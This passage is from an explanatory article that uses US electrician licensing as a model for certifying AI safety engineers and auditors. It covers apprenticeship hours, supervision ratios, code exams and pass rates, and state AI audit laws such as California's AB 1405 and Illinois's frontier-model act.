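# Electrician licensing as a model for certifying AI safety engineers

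## What is a graded licence, and who in AI could hold one?

An electrician's licence is legal permission to install and repair electrical wiring for pay. Most US states and many other countries require one, and it usually comes in grades. A beginner works under supervision, earns the right to work alone by logging hours and passing exams, and may later earn the right to supervise others. Credentials like this, in which each level allows more independent work than the one below, are called graded credentials.

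No similar licensing system exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of early December 2026, neither US law nor UK policy required a person who tests whether a new model could help an attacker shut down a power grid to pass an exam, log hours or hold a permit. The closest thing to an exception is a California statute, AB 1405, which will require some AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 but not to pass an exam. Electricians who wire a data centre therefore face stricter legal requirements than the people who judge whether the model running inside it is safe to release. Whether AI should adopt a similar system depends on what a licence is for and whose work in AI resembles an electrician's.

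Electricians progress through three grades. An apprentice learns on real jobs under a qualified electrician and also attends classes. A journeyperson (most US statutes say "journeyman") has finished that training, which generally takes about four years, and may work without direct supervision. A master electrician can usually plan work, supervise others and take responsibility for a contractor's jobs. A grade's scope of practice is the set of tasks its holders may do.

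### Registration, certification, licence and accreditation

Governments regulate occupations in three main ways, which differ in how much they require of applicants and whom they bar from practising. Accreditation applies instead to the organisations that check applicants.

| Form | Who holds it | What the holder has done | Who may work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (US sense) | A person or firm | Filed a name, address and qualifications with an agency, sometimes with a fee or a bond | Nobody, but almost anyone can file |
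| Certification | A person | Met a standard that a public or private body set, often by passing an exam | Anyone |
| Licence | Usually a person | Met the government's own standard for the occupation | Nobody, if the work is for pay |
| Accreditation | An organisation that certifies, tests or inspects | Shown that it does so competently, impartially and consistently | Anyone, unless some other rule demands it |

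American car mechanics generally hold certificates rather than licences, so a driver can hire an uncertified mechanic they trust, but a householder in a state that licenses electricians can't hire an unlicensed one.

Accreditation bodies vouch for the organisations that issue certificates. In Britain, that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that certificates in AI assurance (the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted) already existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and buyers had trouble telling how good they were.

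"Registration" means something stronger in Britain than in the United States, where a registry may require little more than a form. According to the roadmap, a British professional registration body assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards before admitting them.

California's AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from certain AI audits, as a licensing law would, but its entry conditions are only filing requirements. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An applicant gives a business name, contact details, a list of the state laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and its standard operating procedure. The act requires no exam or minimum experience, and it has no grades.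 The state must also print a notice on the registry that registration is not an endorsement.

The act's competence rule applies to the audit team as a whole. A registered auditor, which may be a person, a partnership or a corporation, must ensure that the individuals on an audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. The auditor initially judges this for itself. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting this rule and the act's independence rules, so an accountancy licence is the only personal licence that counts under the statute. The state agency may later add further standards of competence, which could conceivably include an exam.

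The act is also narrow, covering only audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. It would probably not apply to someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities under a private research contract.

### Why societies credential people at all

An electrician may leave a loose connection behind a plastered wall that works at first but overheats six years later. The householder can't judge the work when it is done. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after paying. By the time a fire starts, the house may have new owners, and the fire may spread to neighbours who never chose the electrician. The delay also weakens the usual remedies. A bad reputation comes too late to warn earlier customers, and a lawsuit needs surviving evidence and a defendant who is still in business.

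These reasons do not all support the same remedy. If the buyer's ignorance were the only problem, certification would be enough, because cautious buyers could look for the certificate and poorer ones could take a chance on someone without it. The case for a licence rests on harm to third parties, since a buyer who takes a chance on a cheap electrician also puts the neighbour's house at risk. Critics have long objected that licensing rules keep out competitors as well as careless workers, and so raise the price of the work. A licence therefore has to improve safety enough to justify the higher price.

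Like electrical work, frontier AI can have hidden faults and harm third parties. But unlike an electrician's customer, a developer that pays an outside firm to assess its model knows far more about the model than the firm does. The UK government says one of the main problems in the AI assurance market is that firms struggle to get the information they need, because their clients worry about commercial secrets or security. The public and the regulator, rather than the buyer, are unable to judge the work, and they rely on a report that the developer bought.

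Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the developer may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted copy. A reader who cannot check the evidence can still ask who signed the report and what that person had to prove before being allowed to sign it. This is about the best argument for a personal credential in AI, and it applies mainly to assessors.

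### Three groups of AI workers

"The people who make AI safe" is too vague a category to license. At least three groups do work relevant to AI safety, and their day-to-day tasks are quite different.

Training engineers run the process that produces a model. One of them might spend a week watching a training run spread across thousands of chips. If the model's error rate jumps, the engineer has to decide whether to go back to a saved copy from the day before or to find and remove the batch of data that caused the jump.

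AI safety engineers also work inside the developer, on measures to keep a system from causing serious harm. A typical task is tuning the filter that blocks requests for help making a dangerous pathogen. The engineer runs several thousand sample requests through the filter, counts the dangerous ones it misses and the ordinary biology questions it wrongly refuses, and adjusts the settings, knowing that every adjustment reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

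Outside assessors work for a different organisation from the developer, and they evaluate or audit either the AI system or the developer's safety practices. If a developer's published safety policy promises to test each new model for hacking ability before release, an assessor might ask for the dated records of the last such test. Other assessors examine the model itself. According to the UK government's roadmap, the access they need ranges from relevant documents to the inner workings of the system. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors of governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A single exam for "AI assessors" would have to cover both jobs or choose one.

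Britain's AI assurance sector employed an estimated 12,500 people in 2025. That figure covers every sort of AI, and the number who work on frontier models must be much smaller.

People move between these groups, and the California act limits the conflicts of interest that result. A registered auditor may not assess its own work, or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit. The rule rightly excludes the engineer who built a safety filter last year, even though that engineer is probably the person best informed to assess it. Independence and expertise are harder to combine here than in house wiring, where thousands of electricians know the same code and have never met the installer.

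In electrical terms, the training engineer is the installer, the safety engineer fits the circuit breakers, and the outside assessor inspects the work afterwards. The electrician's licence is mainly for installers, whereas California's AB 1405 provides for registering outside assessors and doesn't cover the developer's own engineers. Anyone proposing to copy electrician licensing therefore has to specify whether the licence is for the developer's engineers or the outside assessors.

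### Person, organisation or product

A regulator can approve the person who does the work, the organisation that employs them, or the thing they produce. Electrical regulation does all three, so one check may catch a fault that another misses. The electrician holds a licence, the contracting firm often needs its own, laboratories test the switches and cable, and an inspector may check the finished installation.

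In AI, American lawmakers have mostly focused on organisations rather than individuals. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed California's SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version described them as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license such organisations, so firms would hold a true licence.

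Virginia seems to have ordered a study of AI auditing rather than adopted a framework for it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes a law that tells a legislative commission to study the matter and recommend how the state might license auditors. DLA Piper also describes a study. However, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts Virginia, with Connecticut, among the states that already have an AI auditing framework.

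Illinois regulates organisations through registration and a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, from January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is registration in the limited American sense, applied to a company. The auditor must be independent and have appropriate experience, according to DLA Piper's summary of the law, which mentions no exam or personal credential.

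Product approval has advanced less formally. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the federal government's steps on frontier models during 2026 amount to a licensing regime in practice, even though the June executive order behind them disclaims any mandatory licence. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to submit their technology to third-party safety reviews, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it.

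The UK government judged that professional credentials for individuals had more promise in the near term than certifying the processes they use or accrediting their firms. It left certification of AI products out of scope. It objected to certifying processes because methods are still changing, so a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist, and to accrediting firms because there were too few standards to accredit them against. Both objections also apply with some force to certifying individuals, since an examiner needs settled methods and standards to set questions on. The government's roadmap itself warns that creating a regulated professional body straight away may be premature.

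The first test for any personal credential in AI is whether there is agreed knowledge to examine. Electricians have an electrical code, a written book of installation rules. Critics of the Illinois law said it was premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or accepted safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, answers that the audit is modest, since it only checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. The answer is fair, but it defends the audit by narrowing the auditor's job. Examiners could already test whether someone can check records against a framework, but it is much harder to test whether they can judge if the framework was good enough.

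A second test is whether anyone can observe the skill. An examiner can watch a candidate electrician wire a panel and then switch it on. When an assessor reports that an AI model shows no dangerous ability, the model may be safe or the assessor may have examined a dangerous model badly, and the report may not show which.

The last test is whether the holder can stop unsafe work. A master electrician who answers for a job can refuse to energise a circuit. The Illinois auditor writes a report and recommends improvements. If the developer has broken its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation. But the auditor must assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for carrying out its safety framework. Of the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a check on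 whether a particular person inside the company could refuse to proceed.

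## How does an apprentice become a master electrician?

In Utah, an apprentice electrician needs about four years to qualify to work alone and, by the usual route, another four to become a master. Utah is a useful example because it licenses every grade, including apprentices, and publishes the rules and forms for each.

### From first day to master

A 19-year-old who takes a job with an electrical contractor in Salt Lake City needs an apprentice's licence first. The Utah Code's *Qualifications for licensure* requires an application, a fee and the name of their supervisor, but no exam.

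The licence covers the wiring of buildings. The *Utah Construction Trades Licensing Act* doesn't require one for carrying materials, running cable that can't shock anyone or start a fire, or doing minor wiring within ten feet of an existing outlet while installing an appliance. Utah also exempts people who do electrical work for power utilities and railways. Some of the most dangerous electrical work in the state therefore requires no licence, and in effect the employer decides who is fit to do it.

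To become a journeyperson, the apprentice needs 8,000 hours of work and 576 hours of classes. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, the work takes four years, and the classes run alongside it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Electricians Licensing Act Rule* (2025) sets a minimum of 72 classroom hours a semester, or 144 a year, and a pass mark of 75% in each class. The state will credit up to 3,000 hours of work in any 12 months, so an apprentice who works overtime could finish the 8,000 hours in two years and eight months, but the classes must still take at least 48 months.

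An apprentice who skips the classes can still qualify with 16,000 hours of work. The state thus lets 576 hours of class replace 8,000 hours on the job, or about 14 hours of work for each hour of class.

Apprentices then take a written exam, mainly on the electrical code and electrical theory, and a practical exam. They may take these once they have finished their classes and at least 6,000 hours of work, but they need all 8,000 hours for the licence. According to the *Electrical Candidate Information Bulletin* (2026) from Prov, the company that runs the exams, the written exam costs $85, and since January 2026 the candidate's training school has had to approve a first application.

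Several routes lead to the upper grades:

| Grade and route | Study | Work | Shortest usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeyperson, with classes | 576 classroom hours | 8,000 hours as an apprentice | 4 years |
| Journeyperson, without classes | None | 16,000 hours as an apprentice | 8 years |
| Master, by experience | None beyond the journeyperson's | 8,000 hours as a journeyperson | 8 years in all |
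| Master, with a trade-school degree | Associate degree | 4,000 hours as a journeyperson | About 6 years in all, if the degree fits alongside the apprenticeship |
| Master, with an engineering degree | Bachelor's or master's in electrical engineering | 2,000 hours as an apprentice | 1 year after the degree |

The last route skips the journeyperson grade. A graduate engineer with one year on building sites can hold the same master's licence as someone with eight years, provided both pass the exams. Utah evidently thinks theory can replace much of the practice for people who will mostly plan and supervise, though the engineer may then oversee journeypersons with far more hands-on experience.

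Utah also divides the trade by type of work as well as by seniority, with a shorter path for people who wire only homes. A residential journeyperson needs 288 classroom hours and 4,000 hours of work, half the usual amounts, and may work only on buildings that mainly use plastic-sheathed cable, the ordinary kind in American houses.

Every licence lasts two years. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 40*, a rewrite of the licensing act that replaces the present law on 1 January 2027, requires electricians to complete 16 hours of continuing education to renew their licences. It keeps the same years of experience for each grade. If the state revokes a licence, it must refuse that person another for two years.

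### What each grade may do, and who answers for the work

Apprentices in Utah work under "immediate supervision", a looser requirement than the name suggests. On a commercial job, the supervisor must be on the same site but needn't keep the apprentice in view. In a house, the supervisor may be somewhere else but must be available to give directions and to inspect and evaluate the work. From the fourth year of training, an apprentice may work unsupervised for up to eight hours in any 24, which is a normal working day. An apprentice who works 2,000 hours a year can therefore work alone for up to a quarter of the 8,000 hours that count as supervised.

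Journeypersons and masters may both supervise apprentices. The master's licence matters most to someone who wants to run a business. In Utah, anyone who takes on electrical work for pay, except as an employee, counts as a contractor, and only a licensed master can qualify for an electrical contractor's licence. The applicant must also show two years of paid work in construction, take courses in business and law, and carry public liability insurance. So a journeyperson usually works for wages, and the customer contracts with a firm whose licence depends on a master.

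If the job is defective, the customer's first claim is normally against that firm. Utah's new act also requires every contractor to have a "qualifier", a licensed owner, officer or manager who makes the firm's technical decisions and can hire and dismiss staff. The qualifier shares liability with the firm for breaches of the licensing law and may have to bear all of it. If the qualifier leaves, the firm has ten days to tell the state and 60 days to find a replacement before it loses its licence to operate.

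This arrangement blames someone who had the power to prevent the fault, which is much fairer than blaming whoever did the work. But the act also weakens the arrangement, because an electrical firm with five years free of violations may renew its licence by listing the name and licence number of any current employee in the trade, seemingly without showing that this person has any authority.

### Checking the hours

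The division's one-page form, *Verification of Electrician Experience* (2025), covers four years of work. The employer enters the supervisor's name and licence number, the firm's licence number, the dates of employment and the total hours worked at each grade, and someone at the firm signs the form under criminal penalty. Before each exam, the candidate also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that they meet the requirements.

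An official can use the licence numbers on the form to check whether the named supervisor held a licence on those dates, but the hours are harder to verify. Payroll records could settle most disputes. The new act requires contractors to keep copies of pay statements, including the hours of anyone on an hourly wage, for at least three years and to show them to the state on request. An apprenticeship lasts four years, however, so a firm may lawfully have thrown away the first year's records by the time the apprentice applies.

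The person who signs off on an apprentice's hours also has mixed motives. An employer might round up a favourite's hours, or delay the paperwork to keep an experienced apprentice on a lower wage. Criminal penalties discourage employers from making up hours, but they probably do less to prevent generous estimates of hours worked years earlier.

The form also records almost nothing about how well the person worked. The division's rule requires on-the-job training to include measurements of the apprentice's performance, but the form has no space for them and no breakdown of tasks. The closest it comes to an assessment is a yes-or-no question about whether the employer would rehire an apprentice who has left.

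The State of Oklahoma's *Electrical Journeyman* describes a slightly more demanding rule. Oklahoma also requires 8,000 hours, but at least 4,000 must be in commercial or industrial work, so nobody can earn the full licence by wiring houses alone. Formal classes can count for up to 2,000 of the hours, whereas Utah requires classes in addition to the hours.

### How many apprentices can one electrician watch?

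The value of an hour of supervision depends partly on how many apprentices share the supervisor. Many states therefore set a supervision ratio, which limits how many apprentices one qualified electrician may oversee. The Utah Administrative Code's *Conduct of Apprentice and Supervising Electrician* sets the limit at two apprentices on a commercial project and three on a residential one.

*Electrician Supervising Requirements* (Shields, 2021), a survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures, found limits in the statutes of at least 12 states. Utah was not among them.

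| Most apprentices per qualified electrician | States in the 2021 survey |
|---|---|
| One | Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Washington (for general electrical work) |
| One in the supervisor's first year, then usually two | New Hampshire |
| Two | Wyoming |
| Three | Arkansas, Colorado, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska, Oklahoma |
| Depends on the size of the firm | Connecticut |

Connecticut applies its ratio of electricians to apprentices across the whole firm instead of on each job, and the ratio gets stricter as the firm takes on more apprentices. One electrician is enough for one apprentice and three are enough for three, but a fourth apprentice requires six electricians, and ten apprentices require 24. Under Arkansas's limit of three apprentices per electrician, 24 electricians could oversee up to 72.

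The safety argument for a low ratio of apprentices to journeypersons is that beginners often can't recognise their own mistakes, so someone needs time to check their work. A journeyperson with three apprentices and no other work could give each one two hours and 40 minutes in an eight-hour day. Journeypersons have plenty of other work, though, and a mistake can electrocute an apprentice before anyone notices it.

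This is a good argument for having some limit, but it doesn't show what the limit should be. The limits range from one to three apprentices per supervisor, except in Puerto Rico, which allows nine, so legislatures probably didn't start from a shared estimate of how many beginners one person can watch. New Hampshire's approach makes more sense than a flat number because it gives new supervisors fewer apprentices. Utah's statute also allows a separate ratio for fourth-year apprentices, who need less watching.

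The people who set these limits also have an interest in them. In Utah, a state commission makes the rule with the agreement of the licensing division's director, and under the new act six of the commission's seven members will come from the construction trades. Contractors gain from a rule that allows more apprentices per journeyperson, because apprentices cost less, while journeypersons may gain from a stricter limit that protects their jobs.

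The case for loosening the ratios rests on a shortage of labour. The data-centre building boom has made electricians scarce, and it takes experienced ones first. The Texas Tribune reports that a data centre near Abilene offered electricians double what local subcontractors could pay, and that one builder's electrical subcontractor lost two lead electricians and several helpers to it. In a state with Arkansas's ratio, a firm that lost two lead electricians could also legally employ six fewer apprentices. In written testimony to a US House committee in 2026, Natasha Sherwood put private spending on data-centre construction at $50 billion in April of that year. *Aging workforce, immigration crackdown are depleting skilled workers* (Henderson, 2026) reports that contractors and carmakers want faster training and more immigrant workers.

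Judging by rough arithmetic, ratios are probably not the main cause of a statewide shortage. If 100 journeypersons each had one apprentice and training took four years, they could turn out 25 new journeypersons a year. If careers last about 30 years, only three or four of the 100 would retire each year. Even Connecticut's ratio for a firm with 24 electricians would allow about ten new journeypersons a year for every 100. These are upper limits, since many apprentices drop out and many electricians never take on an apprentice. Ratios mostly hurt firms that train apprentices and want to grow quickly.

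Loosening the limit on apprentices per journeyperson lets a firm take on more apprentices immediately, but it produces more journeypersons only after four years, when the construction peak may have passed. Until then, the firm has more beginners and no more people to check their work.

In early 2026, Wisconsin's legislature passed a bill to allow two apprentices per journeyperson in the construction trades, by 54 votes to 40 in the Assembly and 18 to 15 in the Senate. Existing law bars the state from requiring more than one journeyperson per apprentice (Wisconsin Office of the Governor, 2026). The governor vetoed the bill in April, and an attempt to override the veto failed in May (LegiScan, *WI AB241*).

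Supporters of the bill pointed to very large construction projects and to manufacturing returning from abroad. Unions opposed it, citing safety. But The Daily Reporter (2026) found that one local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the main electricians' union, already had an agreement with contractors around Janesville and Beloit that allowed three apprentices per journeyperson. That agreement makes it hard to argue that two are generally unsafe, although the local may know its contractors and apprentices well enough to make three work.

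Connecticut kept its ratio but made exemptions easier to get. Firms used to have to advertise a journeyperson's job on the state's website for at least 30 days before officials would review a request for extra apprentices, according to Inside Investigator's *Partial relief bill seeks to expedite apprentice relief process*. A June 2025 law moved the decision to another agency, simplified the application and listed conditions under which the agency must approve a request. Firms have since used the new process more than 50 times, according to Inside Investigator's *New ratio relief process used over 50 times*. New York has proposed a similar process, in which a training programme could apply for a different ratio if it showed a need and justified the number it wanted, according to the trade blog ULA Network.

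Exemptions seem better than a new statewide ratio because an official can consider who the supervisors are and what the job involves. But exemptions could become routine during a boom, when supervisors are most stretched.

### Where the ladder changes shape

Maryland's approved apprenticeships include the same 576 classroom hours and 8,000 hours of work as Utah's, according to the Maryland Department of Labor's *License Requirements*. Someone without such an apprenticeship needs four years under a licensed master (or a similarly qualified government employee) before taking the journeyperson's exam. The master's exam requires seven years, but the state board may credit up to three of them for formal study. Reaching the master grade can therefore take less time in Maryland than in Utah, depending on how much credit the board gives.

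A journeyperson's independence varies too. In New Hampshire, journeypersons work for and under the direction of a master electrician, according to New Hampshire Employment Security's *Licensed, Certified, and Registered Occupations in New Hampshire 2021* (2021). The same guide lists ten states, including Utah, whose electrician licences New Hampshire could recognise, with an eleventh pending. Recognition agreements are feasible because the states require similar hours and start from the same model code, the National Electrical Code.

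Some states have no statewide sequence of licences from apprentice to master. Arizona had no state journeyperson's licence in 2021 and let cities and counties set their own rules, according to *Apprenticeship Electrical Independent* (2021), Salt Lake Community College's guide for its students. An electrician there could be fully qualified without holding any state document to prove it.

The master grade matters more in Germany. An electrical business there normally needs a master craftsperson, or *Meister*, in charge. The master's exam covers business, law and teaching apprentices as well as the trade. In Utah, by contrast, a journeyperson may start supervising without having shown they can teach.

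### What 8,000 hours can show

Over four years of work, a supervisor learns things about an apprentice that an exam can't show. Almost any candidate will switch off the power before opening a panel while an examiner is watching, but a supervisor sees whether the apprentice still does it late on a Friday, when the job is behind schedule and nobody seems to be looking. The supervisor also sees whether the apprentice admits mistakes or hides them. Over those 8,000 hours, most apprentices will run into faults that no examiner would have thought to set.

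The total hours alone prove much less. If one apprentice spends four years wiring identical flats and another spends the same number of hours on houses, a school and a hospital, their employers could send Utah the same figures. The first apprentice would fail Oklahoma's rule, but only because the work was all residential. Someone who spent 8,000 hours pulling cable through office ceilings would meet it.

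The total number of hours also doesn't measure how good the supervisor was. Utah checks that supervisors hold a licence, but a new journeyperson can supervise apprentices right away. Apprentices tend to copy the people they work beside, including their bad habits. If the supervisor never tests that a wire is dead before touching it, the apprentice may finish 8,000 hours of training believing the test is unnecessary.

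## What does the electrical code exam measure?

An apprentice's employer confirms the hours worked, but an outside company grades the exam. In Colorado and Texas that company is PSI, which runs licensing exams for several US states. Its electrical exams mainly test whether a candidate can find a rule in the National Electrical Code (NEC) and apply it to a described job within the time limit.

### The journeyperson and master exams

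Colorado's journeyperson exam has 90 scored questions. According to PSI's *Candidate Information Bulletin* (2026), candidates have 240 minutes and need 63 correct answers, or 70%, to pass. The exam is open book, and the test centre supplies a clean copy of the code that candidates may not mark. Candidates have two minutes and 40 seconds per question on average, so they will probably run out of time if they have to hunt for every rule without already knowing roughly where to look.

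The master exam has the same length, time limit and pass mark. The topics differ less than the titles suggest:

| Topic in Colorado | Journeyperson questions | Master questions |
|---|---|---|
| General electrical knowledge | 11 | 6 |
| Services, feeders and branch circuits | 9 | 11 |
| Grounding and bonding | 14 | 14 |
| Overcurrent protection | 6 | 5 |
| Conductors and cables | 8 | 4 |
| Raceways and boxes | 5 | 5 |
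| Special occupancies, equipment and conditions | 11 | 20 |
| Electrical devices | 5 | 4 |
| Motors | 6 | 8 |
| Transformers | 4 | 4 |
| Photovoltaics (solar panels) | 2 | 0 |
| Calculations | 9 | 9 |

Most of the change is in the "special" topics, which include places such as hospitals, filling stations and aircraft hangars. The master's questions may also be harder, but the outline doesn't show whether they are.

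Texas separates the grades more clearly. PSI's *Electrician Candidate Information Bulletin* (2026) describes two parts for each grade, one on knowledge of the code and one on calculations, and candidates must score 70% on both. The calculations part for masters has eight questions on the equipment that brings power into a building and six on motors and generators, while the part for journeypersons has four and two. The extra questions suit masters, who plan whole installations. But neither state's master exam has a topic on supervising apprentices, so the states rely on years of experience as evidence that a master can supervise.

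Colorado adds up the marks from all topics, so a candidate can make up for ignorance of one topic with strength in another. Grounding and bonding connections carry stray current safely away and help trip the breaker, but someone could miss all 14 questions on them and still pass by answering 63 of the other 76 correctly. In Texas, however, a candidate who can't do the calculations fails, no matter how well they know the rest of the code.

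### Who passes

Most electrician exam attempts in Texas fail. The pass rates below come from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Electrician Exam Statistics, Fiscal Year 2025*.

| Texas exam | Scored questions | Minutes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeyperson, code knowledge | 56 | 130 | 24% |
| Journeyperson, calculations | 24 | 110 | 21% |
| Master, code knowledge | 70 | 150 | 22% |
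| Master, calculations | 30 | 170 | 19% |

Until March 2025, Texas journeypersons took a single exam, and TDLR's *Electrician Exam Statistics, Fiscal Year 2024* put its pass rate at 28%. The California Department of Industrial Relations' undated *ECU Electrican Certification Statistics* put the pass rate for residential electricians at 31%.

The Texas figures probably count attempts, not people. Candidates may retake the exam as often as they need to, according to TDLR's *Electrician Exam Information*, so someone who fails three times and then passes would add three failures and one pass to the total. If every attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, 58% of candidates would pass within three attempts and 76% within five. Real candidates differ widely in their chances of passing, but the share who eventually pass must be well above the share of attempts that succeed.

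Unlimited retakes also make the exam a weaker filter, because a candidate just below the standard will eventually get a favourable set of questions. Colorado lets someone who fails on a Wednesday try again on Friday. California imposes a 60-day wait, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Electrician Certification Program*, which gives candidates time to study.

A low pass rate doesn't show that an exam keeps out dangerous electricians, because some of the people who fail may wire well but read slowly. Texas offers the exam in Spanish at no extra cost, which removes one obstacle that has little to do with wiring.

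### How test makers build the exam

Developers of a licensing exam usually begin with a job analysis, in which they survey working electricians about which tasks they do, how often, and how much harm a mistake could cause. They use the answers to write a blueprint, which sets the number of questions on each task. A Colorado journeyperson may work in any specialty that state law allows, so the blueprint has to be broad, and even someone who plans only to wire houses must answer questions about elevator shafts.

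Canada's exam for industrial electricians has an unusually detailed blueprint. Alberta Apprenticeship and Industry Training's *Industrial Electrician Interprovincial Qualification* (2026) divides 100 questions among the tasks of the job, with two on safety-related functions and two on tools and equipment. It also lists "Uses communication and mentoring techniques" but assigns it no questions. The test makers evidently consider mentoring part of the trade, but multiple-choice questions are a poor way to test it.

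New questions then need a trial. Colorado's journeyperson and master exams each include up to ten unscored questions and allow 30 extra minutes for them. Test makers generally look at who gets a trial question right, because if strong candidates miss it as often as weak ones, the wording may be ambiguous or the official answer wrong. Candidates can also comment on questions during the exam, and Texas may adjust past results if a comment exposes a mistake.

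The last step is to set the pass mark. In the widely used Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. If the estimates average 70%, the pass mark is 70%.

PSI describes Colorado's pass mark as the minimum a new licensee needs to practise safely, and says each version of the exam has its own standard. But the mark is 70% for every grade in Colorado and for every electrical licence in Texas, from appliance installer to master. Panels judging different questions would be unlikely to arrive at 70% each time. Either the test makers choose questions to suit that mark, or regulators picked the number first, in which case it would be more a convention than a measurement of safety.

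### A code question, worked

One of PSI's sample questions for Colorado asks for the minimum rating of the main disconnect switch in a single-family house with a load of 12 kilovolt-amperes at 120/240 volts. The correct answer is 100 amperes, because the code sets that minimum for a single-family house even when the load is smaller. A candidate who relied on physics alone would divide 12,000 by 240 and choose 50 amperes, the first answer listed.

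Other questions require several steps. Suppose an electrician wants to mount a light switch in a wall box. Two cables enter the box, each with two insulated 12-gauge wires and a bare ground wire, and clamps inside the box hold the cables in place. How large must the box be?

The code limits how much an electrician may pack into an electrical box, since crowding can damage the wires. *All for one and one for all* (Cook, 2025), a column by a master electrician who teaches exam classes, explains the rule in the 2023 edition. Each insulated wire counts as one allowance, as do all the internal clamps together and the first four ground wires together. An ordinary switch counts as two. For 12-gauge wire, an allowance is 2.25 cubic inches.

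| Item | Allowances with two cables | Allowances with three cables |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated wires | 4 | 6 |
| Ground wires | 1 | 1 |
| Internal clamps | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Volume needed | 18 cubic inches | 22.5 cubic inches |

An 18-cubic-inch box is just big enough for two cables and too small for three.

As a shortcut, Cook suggests dividing the number of ground wires by four. This works for four or more, but it counts two ground wires as half an allowance instead of a whole one. The total falls to 16.875 cubic inches, so a candidate who used the shortcut would wrongly approve a 17-cubic-inch box.

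Cook thinks most electricians do not understand box calculations. If so, many of them either forgot the method after the exam or passed without knowing it. Passing without it is quite possible, since only five of the 90 questions on Colorado's exam are on raceways and boxes.

The rule is also only a rough guide to whether everything will fit, so a candidate can answer correctly and still struggle to close the box. It doesn't count the twist-on connectors that join wires, and it allows the same space for a bulky dimmer as for a slim switch.

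The calculation appears to be the same in the 2026 edition, which Colorado's exam has used since August and Texas's since September. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC® Changes* (2025) lists no change to the box rule, section 314.16. *Wired for Change* (Krueger, 2026), which reviews the chapter containing that rule, lists none either.

### Why the question has one right answer

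An examiner can settle the right answer by consulting the electrical code, but an examiner of AI assessors would have no equivalent text. The code is public, and many of its rules are counts, distances or sizes that two people can check independently. Question writers also remove ambiguity. The box question specifies internal clamps because external clamps don't count, and the answer would be 15.75 cubic inches without internal ones. Texas tells candidates to ignore the code's exceptions and optional calculation methods unless a question asks about them.

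The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards organisation, publishes a new edition of the National Electrical Code every three years. Members of the public propose changes, and expert panels draft revisions and give their reasons. The public then comments on the draft, and the panels revise it again. For the 2026 edition, the panels received 3,933 proposals and 1,800 comments, according to EC&M's *Top 25 Changes in the 2026 National Electrical Code* (2025). The NFPA is already accepting proposals for the 2029 edition, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *NFPA explains how 2026 NEC draft changes can be traced and reviewed*.

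The code's revision process can turn a matter of opinion into an exam question. Electricians used to disagree about how many locknuts are needed when a threaded metal pipe runs between two enclosures. Most would have said four, one on each side of each enclosure wall, but some thought two were enough, and the code gave no explicit answer, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *National Electrical Code® 2026 Changes to Chapter Three* (2026). In January 2024, a panel considered a public proposal on the question and drafted a rule requiring a locknut on each side of the wall, to keep the parts firmly joined and able to carry current, according to NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 8 Meeting Output* (2024). The code has required four locknuts since its 2026 edition.

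Revisions can also reverse an answer. Before 2023, the code prohibited bending ordinary house cable to a radius smaller than five times its diameter, but didn't specify which diameter to use for a flat cable. The 2023 edition required the wider one, which doubled the minimum radius for one common cable from 0.925 to 1.85 inches. Independent Electrical Contractors calls the stricter rule extremely difficult to follow inside a stud wall and thinks installers probably ignored it. The 2026 edition makes the limit depend on which way the cable bends, so the smaller radius is acceptable again for the usual kind of bend. For three years, then, the correct exam answer may have differed from what competent electricians did.

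Some rules are open to dispute. The 2023 edition of the code added an allowance for terminal blocks, which are strips for connecting wires. Electrical Contractor's *Avoiding Overfill* describes a question at an industry meeting about how to apply the allowance and whether boxes could end up overfilled. Exam writers can leave such cases out, but electricians and inspectors have to settle them on site.

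The right answer also depends on where the candidate lives, since each state decides when to adopt a new edition of the code. By October 2025, only 20 states had adopted the 2023 edition, according to EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC* (2025).

### Keeping up with the revisions

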